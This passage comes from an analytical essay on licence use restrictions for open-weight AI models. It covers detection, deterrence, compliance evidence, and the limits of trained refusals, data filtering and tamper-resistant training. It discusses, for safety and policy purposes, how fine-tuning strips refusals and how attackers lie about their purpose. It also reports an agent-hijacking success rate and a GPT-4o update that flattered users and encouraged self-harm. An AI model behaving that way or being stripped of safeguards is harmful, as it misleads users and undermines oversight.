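McDuff and colleagues propose several ways to make violations easier to find. One is for developers to adopt tools that collect complaints from the public, modelled on the question-and-answer sites where programmers already discuss licence problems. These tools would work best for violations that outsiders can see, such as a website that sells fake nude pictures.

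They also suggest fingerprinting, which identifies a model even after somebody has renamed it. For instance, a developer might train its model to give a peculiar fixed answer to a secret question. If an unfamiliar model gives the same answer, it probably descends from the original.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena developed a test for whether one model is derived from another that doesn't require planting anything in the original model in advance. The tester only needs to be able to send a model requests and read its answers. Yuskeselieva reports that, on collections covering more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the derivations the test identified were real. Meta could use such a test to decide which uploads to look at more closely, though it would want further evidence before accusing anyone. Fynn might have used one to link Composer 2 to Kimi without finding the identifier.

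But the investigator has to be able to query the suspected model. They can do this if it has been uploaded publicly or is offered as a commercial service, but not if it runs on a scammer's laptop, where they see only text the model has already produced.

Watermarking is meant for that situation. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next word, and watermarking software uses a secret key to influence which one the model picks. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but someone with the key can detect it in a long enough text. McDuff and colleagues cite versions designed to leave the quality of the text unchanged and to survive some editing.

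Watermarking suits a hosted model better than an open one. The provider of a hosted model controls the software that chooses the words, but people who download a model's weights can run them with software that adds no watermark. A developer could try to train the pattern into the weights, but users could weaken it with further training. Henderson and Lemley also note widespread scepticism about whether anyone can label AI-generated content reliably.

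Even if a watermark survived in one of the phishing emails from the earlier example, it might show that Llama wrote the text, but not whether a scammer or a bank sent it. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that little infrastructure exists for identifying violations, even when somebody has correctly traced a model and its outputs. They expect that, without better tools, some developers will try to make their models perform badly in the areas the licence forbids.

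## How much do the clauses deter misuse?

No study appears to have measured whether use restrictions reduce the misuse of open-weight models. Researchers would need to know how often people misuse a restricted model and how often they would have misused it without the restrictions, but they can't observe what people do with weights on their own machines. McDuff and colleagues, who favour such licences, wrote in 2025 that more research was needed on how effective the licences are. Klyman expects use policies to restrain companies but to have little effect on how the average individual behaves.

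The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from research on crime, online contracts and employment, and from counts of licence labels on published models. None of it shows anyone deciding whether to misuse a model, so any estimate of the clauses' effect is rough.

### What a lawsuit threatens

Economists often explain deterrence by comparing what a person would gain from breaking a rule with the penalty they can expect. If a developer enforces its licence through the courts, the formula is:

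expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of identification × chance of a suit × chance of success × loss

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The table applies the formula to two imaginary users. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented figures | Anonymous abuser | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Developer detects the breach | 1% | 50% |
| Developer identifies the user | 20% | 100% |
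| Developer sues | 5% | 10% |
| Developer wins | 40% | 40% |
| User's loss | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Expected penalty | $2 | $200,000 |

These numbers favor the developer, because no developer appears to have sued over a use restriction and any damages could be close to zero. Even with these numbers, the abuser's expected penalty is only two dollars.

Harsher penalties would hardly help. If the abuser stood to lose $500,000, the expected penalty would still be only $20. If the developer detected half of such abusers and nothing else changed, the expected penalty would be $100. To raise it to $5,000, the developer would have to detect half of them, identify everyone it detected, and sue half of the people it identified.

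The company's expected cost of $200,000 is a stronger deterrent, and it leaves out legal costs, which the company might have to pay even if it won. If a defence cost $2 million, also an invented figure, the expected cost would rise by $100,000. Henderson and Lemley think corporate users may follow the terms to avoid a long lawsuit they would probably win. They have also seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. Threats are easy to make, so a company may think a lawsuit is more likely than the record suggests.

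But a company can keep its project without breaking the rule by switching to another model. The electric company in Burlington, for instance, could replace Llama with Gemma 4, whose licence allows any purpose. If the company values Llama at less than $200,000 more than Gemma 4, the threat is enough to make it switch. Meta would then have deterred a breach of its licence, but a language model would still be helping to run the power grid. A scammer can switch just as easily. As more good models come with permissive licences, a restriction on any one model does less to prevent misuse overall.

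### Does certainty matter more than severity?

Real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of detection than to the size of the loss, although the formula predicts that doubling either deters equally. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters than that its severity does. Nearly all the evidence on certainty concerned the chance of getting caught, not what happened afterwards in court. Catching people is the hardest part of enforcement for a developer of open weights.

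A probation programme in Hawaii illustrates how much monitoring it takes to make punishment certain. For *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, Hawken and Kleiman (2009) randomly assigned 493 people to ordinary supervision or to a regime of frequent drug tests and a short, prompt jail stay for each violation. Within a year, police had arrested 47% of those under ordinary supervision for new crimes, compared with 21% of those under the strict regime. A later trial with about 1,500 people in four other American counties found no clear difference in new arrests, so even close monitoring may not be enough, and developers of open-weight models have no comparable way to detect violations.

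The record industry's lawsuits against people who shared music online are a closer parallel, because private companies were suing scattered individuals over digital files. *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee et al., 2006) tracked more than 2,000 file sharers. Sharing fell after the threats, and people who shared many files reacted differently from those who shared few, but plenty of music remained available. This suggests private lawsuits can change some individuals' behaviour. But the industry could see which files an internet address was offering, and it sued thousands of people, whereas AI developers can't see how people use downloaded models in the same way and have no record of suing.

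### How many users know about the restrictions?

Some people would obey a restriction out of respect for the rule, but only if they knew about it, and most people don't read standard terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Programmers choosing a model for a product may be more careful than people buying software, but they would have to be enormously more careful for most of them to know the terms.

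A model's Hugging Face page would be an obvious place to tell users about its use restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most-downloaded models there in January 2026 and found that only 106 of their pages referred to an acceptable use policy. The Chinese company Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it on their pages.

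People who use an application built on a restricted model are even less likely to learn of the restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It grouped licences written for machine learning, such as OpenRAIL and Llama's, into one category. When a model had such a licence, the application kept one only 4.2% of the time. Of 321 applications that used the programming model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's category of licence. By contrast, permissive licences persisted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit with a different sample, found that only 0.4% of applications kept the machine-learning licence.

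In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) also found that 13.2% of 908,449 related models on Hugging Face had lost restrictive terms they should have inherited. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found that licences drift from restrictive towards permissive between one model and the next.

These researchers counted labels, not misuse, but people can't respect a rule that they have never heard of.

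### Why people keep promises they could break

People who know about a term may obey it even if nobody can enforce it. Henderson and Lemley cite law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people feel they should abide by a contract even if the law wouldn't enforce it. In *Intuitive Formalism in Contract* (2015), Wilkinson-Ryan used questionnaires about hypothetical deals and found that ordinary people attach great importance to formalities such as a signature. If so, clicking "I Accept" might create a sense of obligation even in someone who hasn't read the terms. But what people say about a hypothetical contract may differ from what they do when they would gain from breaking a real one.

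In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) surveyed about 11,500 American workers about noncompete clauses, which bar employees from leaving for a competitor. Workers who had signed one were less likely to change jobs even in states that don't enforce these clauses, and they often gave the clause as an important reason for refusing a competitor's offer. They were more likely to give this reason if they believed that their employer might sue or that a court would enforce the clause.

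The survey on noncompetes is the best evidence that an unenforceable clause can change behaviour. But workers know their employer, and the employer can easily find out where they went next, whereas someone who downloads Gemma has no such relationship with Google. The workers who signed noncompetes may also have differed from other workers in ways the survey did not measure.

AI researchers seem to share this attitude. According to Henderson and Lemley, researchers tend to take licence terms seriously, and some have described training a model on a competitor's outputs against its terms as "stealing". One news report alleged that a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained on text from GPT-4, though Google denied training its chatbot on ChatGPT data. Such scruples probably matter most among people who work for known institutions and publish under their own names.

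The formula also leaves out harm to reputation, a concern that led Cursor to acknowledge its use of Kimi without a lawsuit. This harm requires only that somebody discovers the breach and can name the company, so the threat of it does almost nothing to deter an anonymous abuser.

### Which users are likely to comply?

Companies with lawyers are the most likely to comply, since a legal department may read a licence that hardly any consumer would. Some academics also check. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) reviewed the licences of 29 open-weight models before testing them and concluded, for example, that Llama's limit on monthly users and its attribution rule didn't apply to the experiments.

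Even large organisations can be careless about licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 models and datasets that 15 major organisations had published under permissive licences, and found that only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice. Many of the 462 were presumably the organisations' own work, and an owner doesn't breach its own licence by leaving out the text. The finding is therefore better evidence of inattention than of breaches. A company that omits a notice may still be aware of restrictions on use, such as a ban on developing weapons.

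Most companies would not use a model for harassment or phishing anyway. The clauses are more likely to affect legal but risky uses, such as giving medical advice, which BigScience's licence prohibits. A company might drop such a product or get permission first. This may be the clauses' largest effect, but it is a benefit only if the product would have done more harm than good.

The clauses probably have little effect on careless users at present, although many would probably respect a restriction if they noticed it. A student might build a chatbot that gives legal advice without knowing that the licence restricts this. Klyman warns that differences between developers' policies make such accidents more likely, because people who use several models can't remember what each policy forbids. A short warning at download might prevent more accidents than a longer list of prohibitions.

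These clauses are unlikely to deter determined abusers. Much of what they do is already a crime, and people who aren't afraid of prison have little reason to fear a breach-of-contract claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual images of children. A licence might still discourage someone who is only tempted, such as a teenager thinking of making a fake nude picture of a classmate, but a clear warning that this is illegal would probably work better.

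State bodies differ in how much the clauses deter them. A public hospital or a city government in a country with independent courts has lawyers and can't easily hide its use of a model from the developer, so it will probably behave much like a careful company. An army or intelligence service can keep its work secret, and a foreign one has little to fear from a court in California. The Chinese military researchers who adapted Llama even published their work under their own names. If a state considers a model important to its security, a licence clause is unlikely to stop it. A defence contractor that wants the developer's support or future business has more reason to ask for permission.

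### What the restrictions cost

The clauses may discourage people who test whether models are safe. Henderson and Lemley point out that the Llama 3.2 clause on safety measures has no exception for good-faith research. A researcher testing how easily an attacker could remove a model's refusals may have to remove them. A team that expects to publish embarrassing results may not want to ask Meta for permission first.

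Researchers have asked developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who study a model in good faith and follow agreed rules. Klyman cites a review of seven major developers with use policies, which found that none fully exempted researchers. Klyman also cites an open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates called on companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work. Much of this concern involves hosted models, whose providers can close a researcher's account. With downloaded weights, the main obstacle is caution among researchers or their universities' lawyers.

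Nobody seems to have counted the studies that researchers abandoned because of use restrictions. But the restrictions probably deter careful researchers more than they deter abusers, because researchers publish their names and methods. A safe harbour for research would require little of the developer and would remove most of this burden.

Some lawful users may avoid restricted models. Klyman suggests that cautious legal teams may recommend a model without use restrictions. The bans can also cover useful work. Llama 2's ban on operating heavy machinery, for instance, might apply to a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Bans on drug-related content can hinder social services that help people use drugs more safely.

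Yet the restrictions haven't generally driven users away. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models whose licences allow any use were losing share of Hugging Face downloads, mainly to models with acceptable use policies. Evidently, people either wanted those models enough to accept the terms or didn't notice the terms. The figures predate Google's and Meta's switch to Apache 2.0, and they can't show how many more people would have downloaded Llama under a permissive licence.

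False reassurance could do more harm than either of these problems. Henderson and Lemley worry that the terms make people believe there will be some recourse against bad actors when there may be none. A legislator who counts a licence as a safeguard might see less need for a law against the conduct itself. A developer might likewise release a dangerous model it would otherwise hold back. There is little evidence of how often this happens, but the risk is greatest when a company cites its use policy as protection without explaining how it would detect a breach.

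### The case for clauses that nobody enforces

Contractor and colleagues wrote that "licenses are only useful if they are enforced". Other supporters disagree. Longpre, Biderman and colleagues' *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) accepts that licences with use restrictions may keep companies from some uses, but considers them more suitable for setting norms than as binding contracts. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* also treats use policies mainly as a way to set norms. It recommends that developers combine standardised policies with supporting licences and better safety information.

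Use restrictions can influence behaviour through norms, even without lawsuits. One developer whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed for their 2024 paper spoke of a "need for people to think about how to use [models] responsibly". An engineer who is uneasy about a project can show a manager the clause that forbids it, which is easier than starting an argument about ethics. This effect seems plausible, especially in companies, but it depends on people reading the clause. It also doesn't require a licence term, since a developer could publish the same restrictions as advice beside a permissive licence, though an engineer might find it harder to persuade a manager by citing advice.

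A use restriction is weak evidence that a developer takes misuse seriously, because a careless developer can easily copy Meta's list. Klyman found that developers of open-weight models prohibited an average of 24.5 kinds of use, compared with 20 for developers that kept their weights private. One reason might be that a long list is less of a burden when the developer can't enforce it against individuals anyway. Evidence of safety testing is a stronger signal, because testing takes time and money.

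The defenders' strongest practical argument is that the clauses can influence business partners. If a cloud host runs Llama for a customer who is using it for fraud, Meta's policy gives the host a reason to end the service and gives Meta a reason to demand it. But Klyman found little evidence that hosts enforce developers' policies, and most hosts could rely on their own terms. The clauses are most useful when a host's terms don't cover the conduct or when the host is reluctant to act.

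### How researchers could measure the effect

Researchers could test whether the clauses deter misuse by comparing two of Google's models. Google placed use restrictions on Gemma 3, released in March 2025, but dropped them for Gemma 4, released in April 2026. Researchers could collect the derivative models that people published in the first eight months after each release, and count how many had lost their trained refusals or were plainly meant for a use that Gemma 3's use policy prohibits. They would need to test each model, because uploaders' descriptions are unreliable.

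A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because other things changed between the two releases. The researchers should therefore make the same comparison for a family whose licence stayed permissive, such as the Qwen models that Alibaba released under Apache 2.0 in both periods. In an invented example, the prohibited share rises from 4% to 7% among Gemma derivatives and from 5% to 7% among Qwen derivatives. The researchers would attribute one percentage point of Gemma's three-point rise to the change of licence, because Qwen's share rose by two points without such a change.

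That estimate would be right only if the two families would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is doubtful. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that people published about 89 original models without refusals on Hugging Face each month before November 2025, and about 338 each month from then until early March 2026. Nearly all of Gemma 3's eight months came before this jump, and all of Gemma 4's came after it. If the jump affected Gemma more than Qwen for technical reasons, the researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to the licence.

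The licence may also affect how openly people label their work. People who remove Gemma 4's refusals have much less reason to hide where the model came from than people who did the same to Gemma 3, so the number of recognisable derivatives could rise even if people's conduct hasn't changed. Han and colleagues found that half of the models derived directly from the Gemma family had lost their licence information, so researchers would have to trace ancestry by testing models instead of reading labels.

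Other differences are harder to correct for. Gemma 4 may be better at some forbidden tasks, or may refuse fewer requests to begin with. The restrictions on Gemma 3 might have pushed some people to Qwen, which would make Qwen a poor comparison. A published derivative isn't itself misuse, since a researcher may have made it for an experiment. DeepSeek's move from a restricted licence for V3 to the MIT licence for R1 is a second possible comparison, but R1 was a different kind of model and attracted far more attention.

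A randomised experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could recruit several thousand people to download a small model and complete paid writing tasks with it. A random half would see a licence that prohibited fake reviews, and the others would see a permissive one. Everyone could then earn a bonus by writing fake reviews for an imaginary shop, which would mislead no real customers. The researchers could also vary how prominently the download page displayed the rule and whether it mentioned lawsuits, to separate the effect of knowing the rule from that of fearing a penalty.

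Such an experiment could measure the effect on careless and easily tempted users, for whom the current evidence is weakest. It would reveal much less about professional criminals or armies, who wouldn't sign up. Researchers could study those groups by comparing restricted models with permissive ones of similar ability, but only if investigators had recovered the models that offenders used in enough cases.

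## Can trained behaviour take over the work of account enforcement?

Trained behaviour can do only part of the work. The claim that it must do all of it rests on a short argument:

1. Account enforcement, filters that check requests and answers, and the model's trained behaviour protect a hosted model from misuse.
2. When people download the weights, the developer loses account enforcement and can't make anyone run the filters.
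3. Only trained behaviour remains, so it has to prevent all the misuse.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe how hosted models are protected by a combination of training, content classifiers and enforced use policies. A provider can also withdraw a model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Some misuse also fails because the model lacks the necessary knowledge or skill, and the developer can influence what the model is able to do before anyone downloads the weights.

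The claim about downloading is mostly right too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that hosted models share the weakness, because most commercial providers let customers train them further. Researchers have used such training to weaken the safeguards of both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. But a hosted provider can inspect the customer's training examples and close the account, although Casper and colleagues note that detecting disguised attempts is still an open problem.

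The loss of other protections doesn't mean that trained behaviour can replace them, and developers can prevent some misuse before release without relying on refusals. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that continues after release, yet they conclude that the burden moves "upstream to pre-training and outward to the broader ecosystem".

### How closely does training follow the policy?

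If a model refused exactly what its licence prohibited, training could enforce the licence. Meta aimed for something fairly close to this with Llama 2 in 2023. Its technical report listed three groups of risks that Meta wanted training to reduce: crimes such as terrorism and human trafficking; hateful or harmful activities such as defamation and self-harm; and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. Klyman matched this list to the prohibitions in Llama 2's use policy.

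Other developers also linked the training or testing of their models to their use policies at the time. OpenAI said it had reduced the amount of policy-violating content in GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse some requests. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 wrongly treated harmless prompts as violations of its use policy.

These statements describe what the developers intended, and the results could differ. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily gave professional advice that their providers' terms prohibited. Klyman counted this restriction in eight of 30 policies.

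Developers may have deliberately accepted this mismatch. Meta's later Llama policies forbid practising medicine without a licence, which leaves a licensed doctor free to use the model. If Llama refused every medical question, it could not help the doctor with their work or a patient with understanding a diagnosis. Klyman warns that stricter enforcement can cause more false refusals.

This evidence is dated, since Llama 2 is three years old, Henderson and Lemley published in 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated either comparison with 2026 models. Newer tests usually measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection says no other open-weight model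 in its comparison of the best performers refused harmful requests more often.

Beam therefore fails to refuse about one harmful request in nine. If every rewording of a request had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed about nine times in ten. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses one version will often refuse the next. A hosted provider could notice the failed attempts and close the account, whereas a user running the model on a private computer loses only time.

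These tests also don't measure compliance with a licence. The testers decide in advance which requests are harmful, but whether a request breaches a licence can depend on who makes it.

### What the text doesn't reveal

A model has only its input, usually text, to work from. It can often apply a clause about content, such as a ban on malicious code, but it can apply one about purpose only if the user reveals the purpose. It has no reliable way to apply a clause about identity or location. Llama can't identify the Burlington electric company from its questions, or determine whether the hospital asking about a scan is in Lyon or Geneva.

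Other clauses depend on what the user does later. Meta requires businesses to tell their end users about known dangers of an AI system, but the model has no information about what a company has put on its website. A fake review can be identical to one that a real customer wanted help writing. Training a model to refuse requests also can't stop somebody from changing its weights, because that happens outside any conversation.

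More training can't solve the problem of the phishing email, because scammers and legitimate users can send identical requests. Suppose 1,000 people ask, in the same words, for a polite notice saying that a bank has locked an account. Of these, 990 work for banks or design training for bank staff, and ten are scammers. The model can write the notice, which helps the scammers, or refuse, which fails the other 990. Better training might change which of these mistakes it makes, but it can't prevent both. Henderson and Lemley conclude that in many such cases no reasonable technical safeguard is possible.

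Users can lie about their purpose, as the attackers who used Artex did when they presented their work as penetration testing. A developer could train its model to distrust such statements, but real penetration testers would then lose a useful tool, and attackers would try another story.

Models sometimes get better evidence of a user's purpose. If someone asks an AI agent to run a whole phishing campaign, the agent may come across the copied login page and a file of stolen passwords, which make the purpose fairly obvious. Training could teach it to stop at that point. This helps most against careless criminals, since a careful one can use the model only for the innocent-looking parts.

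### What a provider can do that a downloaded model can't

Account enforcement involves several tasks besides refusing requests, and trained behaviour can do few of them.

| Task | Provider of a hosted model | Trained behaviour in downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an openly harmful request | Yes, through training and filters | Yes, unless someone has removed the refusals |
| Notice related attempts | Yes, across an account's history | Only within what the model is given |
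| Check who the user is | Sometimes, by vetting customers | No |
| Make exceptions for trusted users | Yes | No, because anyone can claim to be trusted |
| Act on a victim's complaint | Yes, if it can identify the account | No |
| Correct a newly found weakness | Yes, for every customer | Only for people who install a new version |

In the phishing example, a provider might see that one customer has asked for notices in the names of six banks and then for a way to hide where a link leads. Each request looks ordinary, but together they give the provider a reason to investigate. Meta says it automatically monitors live traffic for its hosted Muse Spark model because no pre-release evaluation is exhaustive.

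A provider can also apply different rules to different users. It could refuse detailed questions about dangerous viruses by default but answer them for a vaccine laboratory whose identity it has checked. A downloaded model responds to the laboratory and a stranger in the same way, so if its developer makes it stricter to stop the stranger, the laboratory loses access too.

Because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's refusals, strict refusals mostly restrict people who don't modify the model, including cautious companies and ordinary users. They may still stop someone who is tempted to misuse a model but gives up when it refuses. However, they provide little protection against someone who has already decided to commit fraud.

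Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues report that training a model on harmless, commonly used data can erode its safeguards. A shop that trains a model on its customer-service records may end up with one that refuses less. If the shop publishes that model, the next user may not know that the original was safer.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model can refuse to explain something it has learned, but the knowledge remains in the weights. Some developers therefore filter the training data so that the model never learns it. If this works, an attacker gains much less by removing the refusals.

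O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, while trying to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. To avoid handling dangerous information, they measured the models' knowledge with a public set of questions about related but fairly harmless biology.

Their filter had two stages. A keyword list flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms, and about 91% of documents passed without further checks. The researchers then used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to remove, which took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

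The filtered models lost no measurable ability on unrelated subjects. They did no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to assess each answer separately, but somewhat better when they could compare the options.

The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed, training them for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted this, and did so for more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. Ordinary further training on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the protection added to a comparison model after training.

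The study has important limits, most of which the researchers point out. The models were small, could not hold a conversation, and were weaker than others of their size. Somebody who can run 100 steps of training can probably run 10,000 at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to find. The dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous dataset might require rarer expertise.

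Filtered models can also use information supplied to them, and they answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the ability to use supplied documents could be an advantage for a hosted model, because the provider could give the missing documents only to users it trusts, but anybody who has the documents can supply them to a downloaded model.

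Later research suggests that developers can filter training data more precisely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. The method worked better on larger models, and the largest needed 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same level of medical ability. That is encouraging for developers of large models, but medicine is a much broader subject than weapons, and removing it would make a model less useful to many honest users.

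OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, after roughly halving several biology datasets used in training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two did about equally well on biology. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective, but halving a dataset is much milder than removing nearly every relevant document, because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

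Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping specialised knowledge out of a model than for preventing bad conduct. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were no more reliably resistant to misuse, and sometimes less. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a virus but not to write an insult. Hacking is also a difficult case for filtering because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

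This greatly limits how much filtering can help enforce the licence clauses described earlier. It might help with Meta's ban on biological weapons, but it can't do much about harassment, fake reviews, fraud or phishing, because a model that writes good ordinary prose already has the necessary skill.

### Training that resists tampering

If a model has already learned something dangerous, developers can also try to make its safeguards harder to remove. One approach is to simulate tampering attempts while training the model. Another, called unlearning, is to try to erase selected knowledge.

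Methods for making models resist hostile training have performed worse in other researchers' tests than in their inventors' reports. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. When other researchers tested the methods, the best withstood only several hundred steps. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also gives an estimate of several hundred steps, but takes it from earlier research, so it isn't a separate measurement.

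Tse and colleagues were no more optimistic in November 2026. They report that unlearning often hides dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, and that weak tests can make a safeguard appear more durable than it is. The difference between a few hundred steps and several thousand may also matter less than it seems, because Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

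Combining these methods could still be useful. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a safeguard after training made their filtered models more resistant to some attacks, including one that put examples in the prompt. But no current method justifies releasing a model if that decision depends on its refusals surviving.

### Testing a deliberately worsened model

A developer can instead test what would happen if someone removed the refusals. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues made private versions that no longer refused harmful requests and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

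The biology results show that testing only the released model can be very misleading. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the experts' baseline. However, the altered version fell short of human experts on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Overall, the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

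The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking performance. The original gpt-oss had never refused any of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. In the harder simulated networks, every version failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. The protection here came from the model's limited ability rather than its trained behaviour.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

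Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better with more data or better tools. They also didn't give rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they may have underestimated what people could already do with those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. Many releases that each add only a little risk could together add a lot, so the researchers recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

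In a survey that mostly describes the field as of 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Tse and colleagues now say developers should treat the test as necessary. They recommend full release only when the risk would be broadly acceptable even if other people maliciously altered the model. A developer that follows this rule doesn't count refusals as a safeguard. It relies on limits to what the model can do, and restricts or delays the release if the model is too capable to meet that standard.

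The rule works for biological weapons and major cyberattacks, where the harm could be severe enough to justify withholding a model, but not for phishing. Any competent language model can write a convincing fake email from a bank, so a developer that refused to accept that risk could hardly publish a language model at all.

### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta's two open-weight releases of 2026 show how a large developer now makes these decisions. According to its model card on Hugging Face, Muse Glimmer falls outside Meta's definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway and rated its risk "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

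Only the chemical and biological rating came from testing Glimmer itself. Glimmer scored highest of three models of similar size on two of six tests of relevant knowledge. Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, beat it on all six. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, for example, Glimmer scored 37.0% and K3 scored 48.0%. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. This is a reasonable argument about added risk, but it depends on earlier releases having been acceptable.

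Meta inferred the other two ratings from Muse Spark, a stronger model that had received the same ratings. The inference would fail if Spark had needed its hosted safeguards to earn those ratings. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a version of Spark that reasons for longer, gives some reassurance. The only area where it says tests without safeguards couldn't rule out high risk is chemical and biological weapons, and Meta tested Glimmer directly in that area.

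The card describes several kinds of safety training, including examples of correct behaviour and rewards for following Meta's policies while still helping with legitimate requests. It doesn't report a test of a version deliberately made less safe. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Glimmer together with filters on its inputs and outputs. Those results are useful to a company that installs similar filters, but they don't show how the model would behave if a scammer ran it without filters.

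Some of Glimmer's training protects its users instead of restraining them. In one test, outsiders who tried to hijack the model while it was working for someone succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Gemma 4 and 40.3% for a Qwen model. Honest users have no reason to remove this protection, so it avoids the main weakness of refusals. But 28.4% is still high for a model that can act on a person's behalf.

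Meta doesn't treat the training as sufficient. It strongly recommends that people deploy Glimmer "as part of an overall AI system with additional guardrails", and suggests asking a human to confirm actions that can't be undone. It also tells developers to do their own safety testing. This is sensible advice for businesses, but Apache 2.0 doesn't require anyone to follow it. The model card's list of out-of-scope uses adds little. It covers illegal uses and any use that Apache 2.0 prohibits, but Apache 2.0 doesn't prohibit any.

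Muse Spark Open is a harder case because it is much more capable. Meta had relied on safeguards to reduce the hosted version's chemical and biological risk to moderate or lower. For the open weights, Meta cited extra safety training and the model's results against its release thresholds. Meta didn't say in its announcement whether the model would still meet those thresholds if someone removed that training, and referred readers to the model card and a forthcoming report. Without that answer, outsiders can't tell whether Meta released the model because its abilities are limited or because it expects the refusals to last.

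## Who else can restrict use after the weights are released?

Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company, which can monitor accounts and close them even though the developer can't. Model hubs can also refuse to host a model, and governments can punish people for what they do with one.

### Companies that run the model for others

If someone rents access to Llama from a hosting company to write phishing emails, the company has their payment details and usually a record of when they used the service. It can add filters that the customer can't switch off, and it can suspend the account if it suspects misuse.

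Hosts may have less reason than the developer to look for misuse, since a scandal is more likely to damage the developer's reputation than the host's. Hosts also compete on confidentiality. Some promise business customers not to store their prompts, so they have few records to search when a victim complains.

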